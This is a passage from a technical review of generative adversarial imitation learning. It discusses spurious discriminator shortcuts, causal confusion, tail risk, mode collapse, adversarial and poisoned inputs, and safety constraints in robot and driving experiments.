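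At DeepMind, Żołna and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to lift, stack and insert objects. For each task, people recorded 100 demonstrations by steering the arm with a hand controller. The discriminator classified single frames, without the expert's actions. An episode lasted 200 steps and scored one point for each step the arm spent in the solved position, but the learner never received that score.

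Their method, TRAIL, makes two changes to GAIL. The first uses *constraining sets*, which are frames from the expert and the learner that differ only in spurious ways. By default these are the first ten frames of each episode, when the arm has hardly begun the task. The discriminator then maximises

G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames)

where G is GAIL's usual discriminator objective. The second term applies only while the discriminator classifies at least half of the early frames correctly. It makes the discriminator unlearn gripper colour or block layout without anyone having to list them.

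The second change, *actor early stopping*, ends the learner's episode once D has been above its median for that episode ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so a block in the air still distinguishes the expert from the learner. Stopping based on the true task reward worked better, but a real user wouldn't have that reward.

The table gives approximate scores out of 200 for lifting a red block, using the best result from the first 12 hours of training. The distractors were one blue and one green block, both irrelevant to the task. Image distortion means random changes to brightness, contrast, cropping and so on.

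| Task | Image distortion | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Lift | No | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with distractors | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with distractors | No | 5 | 10 |

Early stopping alone was enough when there were no distractor blocks. GAIL's score collapsed when the blocks were added, although they didn't change how to lift. TRAIL needed the image distortion as well as the constraining sets.

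Żołna and colleagues traced the collapse to the discriminator memorising the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations, which let it label any other layout as the learner's. Two tests support this. When they started the learner's training episodes from layouts in the demonstrations, GAIL did much better. They also recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. GAIL's discriminator scored the training demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below 0.5, so it classified real expert behaviour as the learner's. TRAIL's discriminator gave both sets similar scores.

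General regularisers don't fix this easily, because the discriminator has to read the red block's position from the image to reward lifting, while ignoring only the other two blocks. A strong regulariser could make the problem worse if the spurious feature is easier to learn. Spectral normalisation helped slightly but still failed with distractors.

Changing the gripper's colour had a similar effect. GAIL with early stopping got worse at lifting, while TRAIL scored higher than the human demonstrators. On four tasks with no deliberate spurious feature (lifting, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and insertion), TRAIL reached the human level on all four. Plain GAIL failed on every task harder than lifting, and cloning completed only part of the lifting task.

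A learner can improve even when its discriminator is useless. Żołna and colleagues tried a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame, which is what a discriminator would give if it used a shortcut to separate the two perfectly. On the lifting task without distractors, the learner still reached about half of TRAIL's score, because the replay buffer also contained the demonstrations and the learner could find out from them which states lead towards the rewarded frames. With distractors, its score stayed below 5.

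TRAIL's main limit is that the designer must know of some data that contain nothing relevant. Żołna and colleagues' statement that the method needs no knowledge of the spurious associations is true of the individual features, but using the early frames assumes that the starting scene contains no information about the task. If an expert driver always moved into the right-hand lane before the recording began, the early frames would show a real preference, and TRAIL would train the discriminator to ignore it. Performance also fell gradually when the sets used more than 20 early frames, probably because the arm had started work by then. The early frames would also miss any difference that appears only later in an episode, such as fading light.

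### Causal confusion in cloned policies

Cloned policies also take shortcuts, but the fault is in the policy, not the reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When that network drives the car, it never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on and the light comes on only when the car brakes.

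More information therefore makes the policy worse, and the usual check on held-out data doesn't detect the problem. When de Haan and colleagues showed the previous action on the screen in Pong, the cloned policy predicted held-out expert actions better but played worse. They also cite a driving simulation by other researchers in which giving the network the car's recent path improved its predictions but nearly doubled collisions, from 3.4 to 6.5.

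De Haan and colleagues' remedy trains one network to act on any subset of the inputs, then finds the right subset by asking the expert or by running the policy and measuring its return. On the simulated robot Hopper, this took tens of episodes. GAIL needed about 1,500, but adding the previous action to the state did not significantly change its training curves. They conclude that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL. That is a broad conclusion to draw from Hopper alone, especially since GAIL never got above chance on their Atari games.

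The conclusion doesn't contradict the TRAIL results. A GAIL driver that waited for the brake light would run into the car in front during practice, and the discriminator would classify those states as unlike the expert's. Practice therefore exposes the cloned policy's mistake, but it doesn't help with a pale gripper, because nothing the learner tries will change the colour. Gripper colour also lets the discriminator tell learner from expert however well the learner acts. The previous action in Hopper doesn't, because a learner that acts like the expert will have the same kind of previous actions.

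Causal confusion is still common in cloned policies. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard", whether one blames confusion about causes or covariate shift, and notes that no fix has been shown to carry over from one case to another. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that should pick up a coffee cup but learns to reach for the spot beside a bowl, because the bowl was always next to the cup in the demonstrations. In the paper's method, people put physical markers on the objects that matter and describe what they are attending to. Pointing out what is relevant while demonstrating may be easier for a person than providing the examples of what is irrelevant that TRAIL needs.

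### Varied data and matched data

In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) try to remove spurious features without requiring anyone to identify irrelevant frames. Their method needs data from several settings, such as demonstrations from different laboratories. It multiplies the discriminator's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if changing w slightly would improve the classification in any setting. Suppose the demonstrations are much brighter than the learner's images in one laboratory and only slightly brighter in another. A discriminator that relies on brightness will be too confident in one laboratory or not confident enough in the other, so it incurs the penalty. But if the gripper is equally pale in every laboratory, the penalty won't discourage the discriminator from relying on its color.

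The results are uneven. On the simulated robot Ant, with SAC and ten demonstrations, the penalty raised GAIL's score from 2,163 to 4,291, almost equal to the expert's 4,304. On HalfCheetah with PPO, an ordinary gradient penalty scored much higher, 4,118 compared with 2,788. Ovinnikov and Buhmann report a consistent benefit in a simple navigation task where the experts differed, but in their results the penalty beat the unpenalised version in only 16 of 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and number of discriminator updates. The robot tasks had no deliberately added spurious feature, so the gains there may come from ordinary regularisation. Ovinnikov and Buhmann had not yet tried the method on images, where the problem is worst.

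Another approach is to make the two sources of data look alike before the discriminator sees them. Demonstrations for humanoid robots usually come from recordings of people, and fitting a person's movements to a robot's body can leave feet that slide along the floor or sink into it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, point out that a discriminator can use these artefacts, instead of the movement itself, to recognise the demonstrations. They train a second policy to follow the recordings in the simulator and use its movements as the expert data, so that both sets of data obey the same physics. In their simulations, the discriminator no longer became overconfident early in training. The method needs a second policy and a hand-written reward for following the recordings, though avoiding hand-written rewards was part of GAIL's purpose.

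For video demonstrations, *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) trains an image encoder to keep information about completing the task and discard visual distractors. The discriminator then works on the encoded images. The random changes used to train the encoder depend on the type of visual mismatch, so here too the designer supplies some knowledge of what is irrelevant.

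### A healthy-looking run that played badly

Klask is a tabletop game in which two players move magnetic pegs from beneath the board and try to knock a ball into each other's goal. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, ETH Zürich, 2026) tests standard imitation methods on a simulated version of a robotic Klask board. The state is 12 numbers giving the positions and velocities of both pegs and the ball, and the action is a velocity for the controlled peg.

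After about five million steps of GAIL training, the discriminator could barely distinguish the learner from the expert. Its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.693 of a discriminator that always outputs ½, and its accuracy was 55–60%. But Sohm and colleagues judged the learner's play to be poor. It mostly drifted passively towards the centre, and 20% of its episodes ended with its peg in the goal, compared with 16% for a cloned policy. It did have a goal ratio of 1.36 in games against the cloned policy.

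They then tested the discriminator on held-out expert data, varying only the distance between peg and ball and recording the discriminator's log-odds. The log-odds fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0. The discriminator had therefore learned that the expert stays close to the ball, which is sensible. But a rank correlation measures only order. The log-odds fell only from 0.09 to 0.00, so D ranged only from 0.52 to 0.50. With GAIL's usual formula, the reward would be 0.74 right next to the ball and 0.69 as far away as possible.

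This weak signal may not explain the poor play, because a difference in action size could also have caused it. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second in either direction, while the learner could go up to 1.0 and reached that limit on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues warn that the discriminator may have separated the two by the size of the actions alone. They therefore treat the probe as a measure of how the score responds to the state, and not as an explanation of the failure or evidence of a basic flaw in GAIL. The results also come from a single trained policy.

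The action limits also make the discriminator's accuracy of only 55–60% look odd. If the learner moved at full speed during training too, a speed threshold of 0.2 metres per second would have classified nearly every pair correctly. The accuracy may have been low partly because the program froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the learner's data exceeded 75%. This keeps the accuracy curve in a healthy range whether or not the learner is improving.

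### What accuracy can and cannot show

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, found much the same problem with both a highly accurate discriminator and a less accurate one. They trained a seven-billion-parameter robot policy, which acts on camera images and a written instruction, to put an object on a plate. Its success rate started at 26.2%. In one early run, the discriminator's accuracy reached almost 0.998 within a few steps, and the policy's success rate ended at 25.4%. When they trained the discriminator less strongly, its accuracy stayed between 0.7 and 0.8, and the policy's success rate stayed at about 26%.

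A later version had an accuracy of about 0.78 and again showed no improvement. Zhu and Wang then kept the discriminator's settings but raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold, and success reached 68.8%. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not fully explain the gain, but the accuracy curve had given no sign that the policy's training was the likely bottleneck. With a reward of pure random noise, success still briefly peaked at 42% during training, so a brief peak is poor evidence of imitation.

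The discriminator's accuracy would be near 50% if the learner matched the expert perfectly, but also if the discriminator were too small, had trained too little, or lacked the input that would reveal the difference. An accuracy near 100% can mean that the learner behaves badly or just that its gripper is a different colour from the expert's. Pausing the policy and retraining the discriminator, as Diwan and colleagues did, is a stricter test, but it doesn't show which difference the discriminator is using. The TRAIL experiments used a check with held-out demonstrations that takes little effort and needs no true reward. If the discriminator scores new expert data much lower than the expert data it trained on, it has memorised something specific to the training data.

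The choice of inputs also limits what the discriminator can reward. Zhu and Wang's discriminator received eight joint positions and nothing about the object. In one test episode, the arm put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. In their best run, 76.6% of episodes succeeded at some point, but only 58.6% ended in success. The lack of object information may not be the cause of this gap, because a comparison method without a discriminator had a similar one. *PhysHSI* (2025), which covers a humanoid that carries objects, included the object's position in the discriminator's input and describes this as crucial because it lets the discriminator score approaching, picking up, carrying and placing differently.

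### Probing a learned reward

A designer can also choose a discriminator that people can interpret. For text, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the discriminator to eight named features. People can inspect its coefficients, but it can't detect differences that those features don't capture.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, probed ordinary neural networks with *saliency maps*, which show which parts of an input affect the reward most, and *counterfactual inputs*, which are hand-made examples that test a specific guess. They trained their reward networks directly on the true reward, which should be easier than learning one adversarially, but the networks still relied on shortcuts. In the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, it relied on the ball instead, because the displayed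 score changes one step too late to be useful.

In a small grid world, the agent received a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The saliency map suggested that the reward network ignored the agent's previous position, so Michaud and colleagues removed the goal block from the image. The network output a reward close to 1. It had learned to give a high reward whenever no goal was visible, which in training happened only when the agent was standing on the goal.

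Despite this seemingly serious fault, a policy trained on the same reward in a new world with two goals did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. The reward's values had changed a great deal without much change in the behaviour it favoured. Probes of this kind can reveal what a reward depends on, but they don't predict how a policy trained on it will act. Michaud and colleagues describe a world where the same fault would be disastrous, because the learned reward would send the agent straight to an object that removes every goal block from the grid.

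## Which safety failures remain after training succeeds?

Most of the scores so far are averages over many episodes, and the theorems bound the average loss. A learner can match the expert's average and still fail badly on occasion, lack a manoeuvre that the expert seldom needed, or go wrong when a sensor reading is slightly off. It can also faithfully copy an unsafe expert, which is success under GAIL's objective.

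### Rare disasters

Suppose one walking robot earns a reward of 3,000 in every episode. Another earns 3,300 in 90% of its episodes but falls early in the rest and earns 300. Both average 3,000. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at the 0.9 level is the average reward over the worst 10% of episodes, which is 3,000 for the first robot and 300 for the second.

*Value-at-risk* (VaR), a simpler measure, is the threshold that separates the worst 10% from the rest. By the usual definition it is 3,000 for the first robot and 3,300 for the second, so the robot that falls looks better. VaR ignores whatever lies beyond the threshold, which *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) gives as a reason to prefer CVaR when disasters are rare.

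*RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) used the true cost function to plot the costs of 250 episodes from the expert and 250 from a GAIL learner on Hopper and Humanoid. The learner's costs had heavier tails, meaning that extremely bad episodes were more common.

Their remedy, Risk-Averse Imitation Learning (RAIL), adds an estimate of CVaR to GAIL's objective:

ν + E[(Z − ν)⁺] / (1 − α)

Z is an episode's total learned cost, ν is a threshold that the program adjusts during training, and (Z − ν)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. With α = 0.9, the formula multiplies that excess by ten, which pushes the policy harder to avoid its worst episodes. RAIL needs no extra information from the user, but it never receives the true cost, so the discriminator determines which episodes count as worst. If the discriminator relies on a spurious feature and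 gives a dangerous episode an ordinary score, the extra term won't help.

The table shows the average reward in the worst 10% of episodes (higher is better).

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL did worse than the expert on four tasks and better on Walker, while RAIL beat GAIL on all five. However, each figure averages about five of the 50 episodes run per agent, so one or two early falls could change it a lot.

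CVaR also gets worse when every episode is slightly worse, so a poor CVaR doesn't necessarily mean rare disasters. On Reacher, GAIL's CVaR was about twice as bad as the expert's, yet Santara and colleagues saw no heavy tail in the histogram. On Humanoid, the failures were not rare. About a tenth of GAIL's episodes scored 2,641 or less, while about a tenth of the expert's scored 9,840 or less.

A year later, Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) used the same GAIL code in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* and did not see such poor tails. They found this unsurprising because the MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so nearly all the variation between episodes comes from the policy's own random choices. They also thought one of the gradient formulas in the RAIL paper was wrong and corrected it in their version.

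They added noise to the forces in CartPole and to the rewards in Hopper and Walker to create some real risk. Their method requires the learner's CVaR to be no worse than the expert's, whereas RAIL compares the learner's tail with the expert's average behaviour and so ignores how much risk the expert takes. The next table gives average rewards over ten random seeds, for all episodes and for the worst 30%.

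| Task | Episodes | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | All | 333 | 296 | 315 | 319 |
| CartPole | Worst 30% | 294 | 109 | 163 | 208 |
| Hopper | All | 6,096 | 5,428 | 5,638 | 5,622 |
| Hopper | Worst 30% | 5,590 | 4,913 | 5,141 | 5,202 |
| Walker | All | 7,651 | 6,542 | 6,894 | 6,921 |
| Walker | Worst 30% | 6,440 | 5,341 | 6,012 | 6,111 |

On Hopper and Walker, GAIL's worst episodes fell short of the expert's by almost exactly as much as its average did (677 and 668 on Hopper, 1,099 and 1,109 on Walker). GAIL therefore seems somewhat weaker overall on these tasks, but not especially prone to disastrous episodes. On CartPole, its average was only 37 below the expert's, but its worst 30% of episodes were 185 below the expert's worst 30%. The CartPole comparison is a little unfair to GAIL, because Lacotte and colleagues had trained that expert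 specifically to have a good CVaR, which measures performance in the worst episodes.

The new method's lead over RAIL was within the margin of error on Hopper and Walker. Lacotte and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage only when they averaged over the ten best of the last 100 policies, which a user who doesn't know the true cost function can't identify. All the methods were given 100 demonstrations, far more than GAIL usually needs, because only the bad episodes provide information about the tail.

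Lacotte and colleagues also proved that matching the expert on average can't guarantee a similar tail. If the learner's and expert's occupancy measures are a distance δ apart, the gap between their CVaRs can be at least δ divided by the share of episodes in the tail, or 100δ for the worst 1%. The distance here is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The occupancy measure mixes all episodes together, so it dilutes a fault that appears in only one episode in a hundred. The theorem describes a worst case, so it doesn't show how often GAIL learners have such faults. RAIL's original comparison is weak support for a general claim that GAIL is prone to disasters, because no later study appears to have independently repeated it.

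### Behaviours the learner never acquires

An expert driver might spend 0.1% of driving time braking or swerving in an emergency. Suppose a learner copies everything else perfectly but never makes these manoeuvres. The imitation would look nearly perfect on any measure used to monitor training. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert would be about 0.00035, out of a maximum of 0.693, and even the best possible discriminator would classify only 50.05% of state-action pairs correctly.

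The earlier bound on lost return offers little reassurance, because it assumes every reward lies between 0 and 1. If the penalty for a crash can be 10,000 times the reward for one ordinary step, the same bound with γ = 0.99 allows an average loss of 1,000, compared with a total return of 100 from ordinary driving.

Practice may reveal the gap, because a crash takes the learner to states that the expert never visits. This works only if the simulator produces emergencies often enough. If a designer made them more frequent, the learner's data would differ from the expert's for a reason unrelated to its driving, and the discriminator could use that difference to tell the two apart.

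Behaviour cloning has the same problem. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025), which studies only cloning, shows that weighting every recorded state-action pair equally biases the policy towards common behaviour. Its example is driving data with very few jaywalking or hidden pedestrians.

Adversarial training can also cause *mode collapse*. A GAN may produce only a few kinds of image because those are enough to fool the discriminator. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes the equivalent for a policy, which produces a narrow set of trajectories instead of the full variety in the demonstrations.

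Hausman and colleagues found that plain GAIL can fail to learn some skills when the demonstrations mix several. Their simulated walker had examples of running forwards, running backwards and jumping, but learned only to jump. Their humanoid had examples of running in both directions and balancing, but learned only to balance. The skills GAIL missed weren't rare in the demonstrations. On a reaching task, it reached only one target when there were two, and two when there were four.

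Other learners blend behaviours instead of dropping them. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, recorded a person overtaking another car in a driving simulator, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A GAIL learner passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once in front. The discriminator scores one state-action pair at a time, so a manoeuvre that combines parts of two others can still score well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe GAIL as averaging over strategies and producing behaviour that matches none of the experts'.

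Researchers disagree about whether minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence leads a policy to drop some of the expert's behaviours or to blend them. Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, say that it makes the policy concentrate on a few behaviours. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) says that it pushes the policy to cover all of them, which results in interpolation. In principle the divergence reaches zero only if the learner shows every behaviour as often as the expert does, so both failures come from imperfect training or from a policy network that can't represent the choice. For example, a policy that draws its steering angle from a single bell curve can't properly represent a choice between steering left and right around an obstacle. If it centres the curve between the two, it drives into the obstacle. The 2019 paper argues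 that learning just one way round is often enough. That is sensible when the behaviours are interchangeable, but not when the policy could drop one that is needed for safety, such as an emergency stop.

### Recovering behaviours with a latent code

InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a *latent code*, drawn at random at the start of each episode and then kept fixed. Another network, Q, predicts the code from the learner's states and actions, and the policy gets extra reward when the prediction is right. Different codes therefore have to produce recognisably different behaviour, without anyone labelling the demonstrations, while the discriminator keeps all of it close to the expert's.

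Trained with two possible codes on 80 recordings of overtaking, the policy learned to pass on the left under one code and on the right under the other. Q assigned 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for a standard clustering method and 50% for guessing. Hausman and colleagues developed much the same idea at about the same time. Their version recovered all three skills on both robots, though the humanoid ran backwards less well than its expert. They also note that if Q's loss is high or rising, the policy is probably doing the same thing whatever the code. This check doesn't require the true reward.

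Wang and colleagues replaced the random code with a summary of one demonstration. They first trained a network to compress each demonstration into a list of numbers, then gave those numbers to both the policy and the discriminator. This creates a separate reward function for each demonstration, so a policy can't score well on all of them with a single behaviour. On a simulated walker with 60 different experts, plain GAIL merged their movements and produced much less variety, while the new method imitated individual demonstrations. On the humanoid, the new method's policy fell less often than the cloned policy it started from.

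Later researchers were less satisfied with latent codes. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing methods did not imitate the individual behaviours properly. Collapse also reappeared in ASE, a GAIL-style method for large collections of human motion. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), a successor, CALM, reduced this collapse by giving the discriminator information about the motion to imitate, much as Wang and colleagues had done.

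These methods have more trouble with rare behaviour because they usually sample every code equally often. If 99% of the demonstrations show walking and 1% show jumping, a learner that reserved one of two codes for jumping would jump half the time, and the discriminator could easily distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. Training therefore favours using both codes for slightly different walks.

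In *Ess-InfoGAIL*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023) let the program learn how often to draw each code and used behaviour labels for 0.5% to 2% of the data. They measured how well the codes matched the real behaviours on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

| Task | GAIL | InfoGAIL | Ess-InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 6 targets | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Pusher, 6 goals | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
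| Walker, 3 behaviours | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid, 3 behaviours | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

On Reacher, Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.70 when the most common behaviour had 20 times as much data as the rarest. At 200 to 1, with only about two episodes of the rarest behaviour, it scored 0.63, while InfoGAIL scored 0.29. *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) uses a similar approach for recordings of dogs, which walk far more than they jump.

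This test is the closest of these to the missing emergency manoeuvre, but it isn't very close. The score covers all the behaviours together, so it doesn't show how well the robot performed the rarest one. The user must also set the number of behaviours in advance and label examples of each, so they must already know that the manoeuvre exists. And a learner that has the manoeuvre under code 3 is no safer if it is running with code 1 when a pedestrian steps out, so something must also decide when to switch. In one of Hausman and colleagues' tests, a gripper had to grasp a block and then push it, and a person changed the code by hand between the two. Wang and colleagues blended from one behaviour to another mid-episode, which often worked but not always.

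### Changed and hostile inputs

A policy trained on accurate sensor readings may have to act on noisy ones. *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness* (Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) tested this problem in GAIL using simulated walking and running robots. Its method adds a penalty that discourages both the policy and the discriminator from changing their output sharply when the input changes slightly. The resulting policies did significantly better than those from earlier GAIL-type methods when observations were noisy at test time. However, the tests used random noise rather than the errors an attacker would choose to do the most harm.

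*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied deliberately chosen errors using recordings from real road junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany. Each of the three models received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the nearest road users, and predicted the car's path over the next 20 time steps. Two models were trained by behavioral cloning, one with a simple network and one with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The third added a GAIL-style discriminator to the simple network.

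With accurate inputs, all three predicted the end of the path to within about 9 centimetres. The table shows the error in metres when small changes to the inputs were optimised over several rounds to mislead the model.

| Junction | Cloning, simple network | Cloning, transformer | GAIL-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

Each model did best at one junction. Mohan and colleagues write that the simple cloned network degraded most under this attack, but at the first junction it degraded least. A weaker attack, which changed the inputs in a single step, caused errors of about 1.9 metres in every case except one, where the GAIL-style model was off by 3.0 metres. Many of the misleading predictions were smooth paths that a car could follow, so a check for impossible movements would miss them.

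The experiment is better evidence about cloning than about GAIL. The GAIL-style model learned entirely from recordings, with a supervised loss alongside the adversarial one, so it never practised driving or saw the consequences of its own mistakes. None of the predictions controlled the car either, so errors couldn't compound, which is the problem GAIL's practice is supposed to reduce. The results do show that adding a discriminator isn't enough to make a policy robust to attack. GAIL is "adversarial" in a different sense, since its training doesn't involve tampering with the policy's inputs.

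In a *poisoning* attack, someone alters the demonstrations before training. GAIL's objective offers no protection, since the discriminator treats every recording as the expert's. An alteration that affects only a rare situation might barely change the average score, for the same reason that a missing emergency manoeuvre barely changes it. Experiments by Memarian and colleagues and by Mohan and colleagues changed inputs at test time, so they provide no evidence about poisoning. Research on accidentally flawed demonstrations is more relevant, but it probably understates the danger because accidental errors aren't chosen to cause harm.

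### Copying the expert's faults

If 20 out of 100 recorded drivers tailgate, a learner that matches the recordings exactly will tailgate in about 20% of its episodes. More training data of the same quality would help the learner match that rate more closely, not lower it.

One remedy is to weight each demonstration in the discriminator's objective, so that the learner tries to match the weighted mixture. With a weight of 1 for careful drivers and 0.25 for tailgaters, the tailgaters' share falls from 20% to 5/85, or about 6%. Choosing the weights is difficult because nothing in an unlabelled recording marks it as bad.

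*Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning with Mixed Qualities of Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses a set of labelled demonstrations to help estimate the quality of the unlabelled ones, because corrupted demonstrations can significantly degrade a learner's performance. A person therefore has to assess some of the data, and the estimates will be only as good as that assessment.

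Ranking is easier for the person, who only has to say which of two demonstrations is better. A program can then fit a score that puts the better one higher, and use the score as a reward or to set the weights. In principle, the learner can do better than its best demonstration by extrapolating from the rankings. But the extrapolated score has the same dangers as any learned reward in states that the training data don't cover.

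*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) tries to do without ratings. Its method repeatedly selects the demonstrations that best match the learner's current behaviour. These may be poor ones early on, but the paper argues that the learner moves towards the good ones as it improves. The paper reports that the method was effective on two sets of simulated robot tasks. The lack of ratings is a serious limitation for safety, because a habit such as tailgating can be skilful, consistent and common, and a method that uses only behaviour gives little basis for rejecting it.

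A method that recovers rare expert behaviours may also recover rare mistakes. A driver's one emergency stop and one lapse of attention are both unusual expert behaviour to the discriminator, and mode collapse may drop both. Telling them apart requires information from outside the demonstrations.

### Adding safety requirements

A designer who can't write a full reward function may still be able to list a few things the learner must avoid. InfoGAIL allows for this by adding a hand-written reward to the learned one, and Li, Song and Ermon suggest penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In their test of what each component contributed, adding a reward that encouraged faster driving raised the average distance driven from 1,124 to 1,227, slightly above the human's 1,204. Because that reward was for speed, the result is little evidence of how well a safety penalty works.

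A penalty also allows trade-offs. If an unsafe shortcut earns the learner 50 more points over an episode for resembling the expert and brings a 30-point penalty, the learner takes the shortcut. A *constraint* instead limits the total safety cost, and the learner can optimize its other objectives only within that limit. The risk-sensitive version of GAIL uses such a constraint, but its limit is the expert's own CVaR under the learned cost, so it can't correct an expert who takes too many risks.

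*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) uses a cost limit set by the designer. Its method collects the learner's own episodes, imitates those with high reward and acceptable cost, and avoids the others. A version that accounts for tail risk counts an episode as good only if its cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations is within the limit. This version earned more reward than two other risk-aware methods at the same expected cost. However, the method needs both a reward and a safety cost for every episode, while GAIL was originally meant to work without the reward. A constraint on average cost also permits occasional disasters if the other episodes' costs are low enough to keep the average within the limit.

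### Danger during practice

Behavioral cloning trains a policy without running it, but a GAIL learner has to act throughout training, including while it is still incompetent. Li, Song and Ermon report that their driver often collided or left its lane early in training, even though it started from a cloned policy. In the 2016 experiments, training on Hopper took 25 million steps. If one step in 100,000 were dangerous, the learner would take 250 dangerous steps before the finished policy could be tested for safety.

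Methods that aim for a safe final policy can still be dangerous during training. RAIL estimates tail risk from the learner's own bad episodes, so the learner has to experience some. Santara and colleagues acknowledge that their learner must act during training, and suggest letting it practise in a simulator while it learns from real-world demonstrations. This makes crashes harmless, but the discriminator then compares real recordings with simulated ones and may learn to recognise the simulator instead of differences in behaviour.

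## What happened when the method was used for driving and robots?

Researchers first used GAIL in driving to simulate realistic human traffic, and later to plan a self-driving car's own path. All the GAIL driving results below come from simulators, which mostly replay recordings of real roads. Researchers have since used a modified version of GAIL, developed for animated characters, on physical robots. This version uses a hand-written reward for the task alongside the discriminator.

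### Imitating highway drivers

Developers test self-driving software in simulation because it would take too many road miles to measure rare accidents. The other cars in the simulation therefore have to drive like people. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues trained GAIL on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two California highways (*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2017). The learner controlled one car's acceleration and turn rate. Its inputs included the car's position in its lane and readings from 20 simulated laser beams, which measured the distance and relative speed of nearby vehicles.

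Each policy ran 20 times on each of 1,000 ten-second driving scenes. Behavioral cloning followed the recorded drivers more closely for about the first two seconds, but then its errors built up. Over the full ten seconds, GAIL collided considerably less often and spent much less time off the road. It also came closest to the human rate of lane changes. Its steering was less lifelike because it kept switching between slight left and right turns on straight stretches.

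The simulator exaggerated the number of collisions because the other cars followed their recorded paths and could do little more than brake in an emergency. Even a rule-based driver that should never collide had collisions about as often as the best GAIL policy.

Survival bias may also explain some of GAIL's advantage, because the reward was −log(1 − D) and a run stopped when the car crashed or left the road. The comparison didn't include a learner with a constant reward, so we can't tell how much the discriminator contributed.

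Kuefler and colleagues also left the car's previous action out of the inputs, because policies that received it relied on it too heavily and drove worse. This gives reason to doubt de Haan and colleagues' later conclusion that causal confusion is not an issue for GAIL, although Kuefler and colleagues don't say whether the problem affected GAIL, cloning or both.

### When every car is an imitator

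A policy that drives one car well among recorded human drivers can fail when copies of it drive all the cars. Each copy makes small mistakes that no recorded driver made. These mistakes put nearby copies in unfamiliar situations, which is another source of covariate shift, and cause them to make mistakes too.

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018) adapted GAIL to control many simulated cars at once. Their method, PS-GAIL, trains the cars together with one shared policy, but each car acts on its own observations. Training began with a few controlled cars, added ten more every 200 iterations, and used 100 in the last phase. In 20-second tests, the errors of a policy trained on a single car grew rapidly as it controlled more cars, while PS-GAIL's grew much more slowly. PS-GAIL also caused fewer collisions and less hard braking.

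Sharing a policy assumes that all drivers want the same things. Song and colleagues studied the more general case, in which agents may have different or conflicting goals. This case raises two problems that a single learner doesn't face. First, each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Second, there may be several stable outcomes. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass if both move to their own left or both move to their own right, but not if they choose differently.

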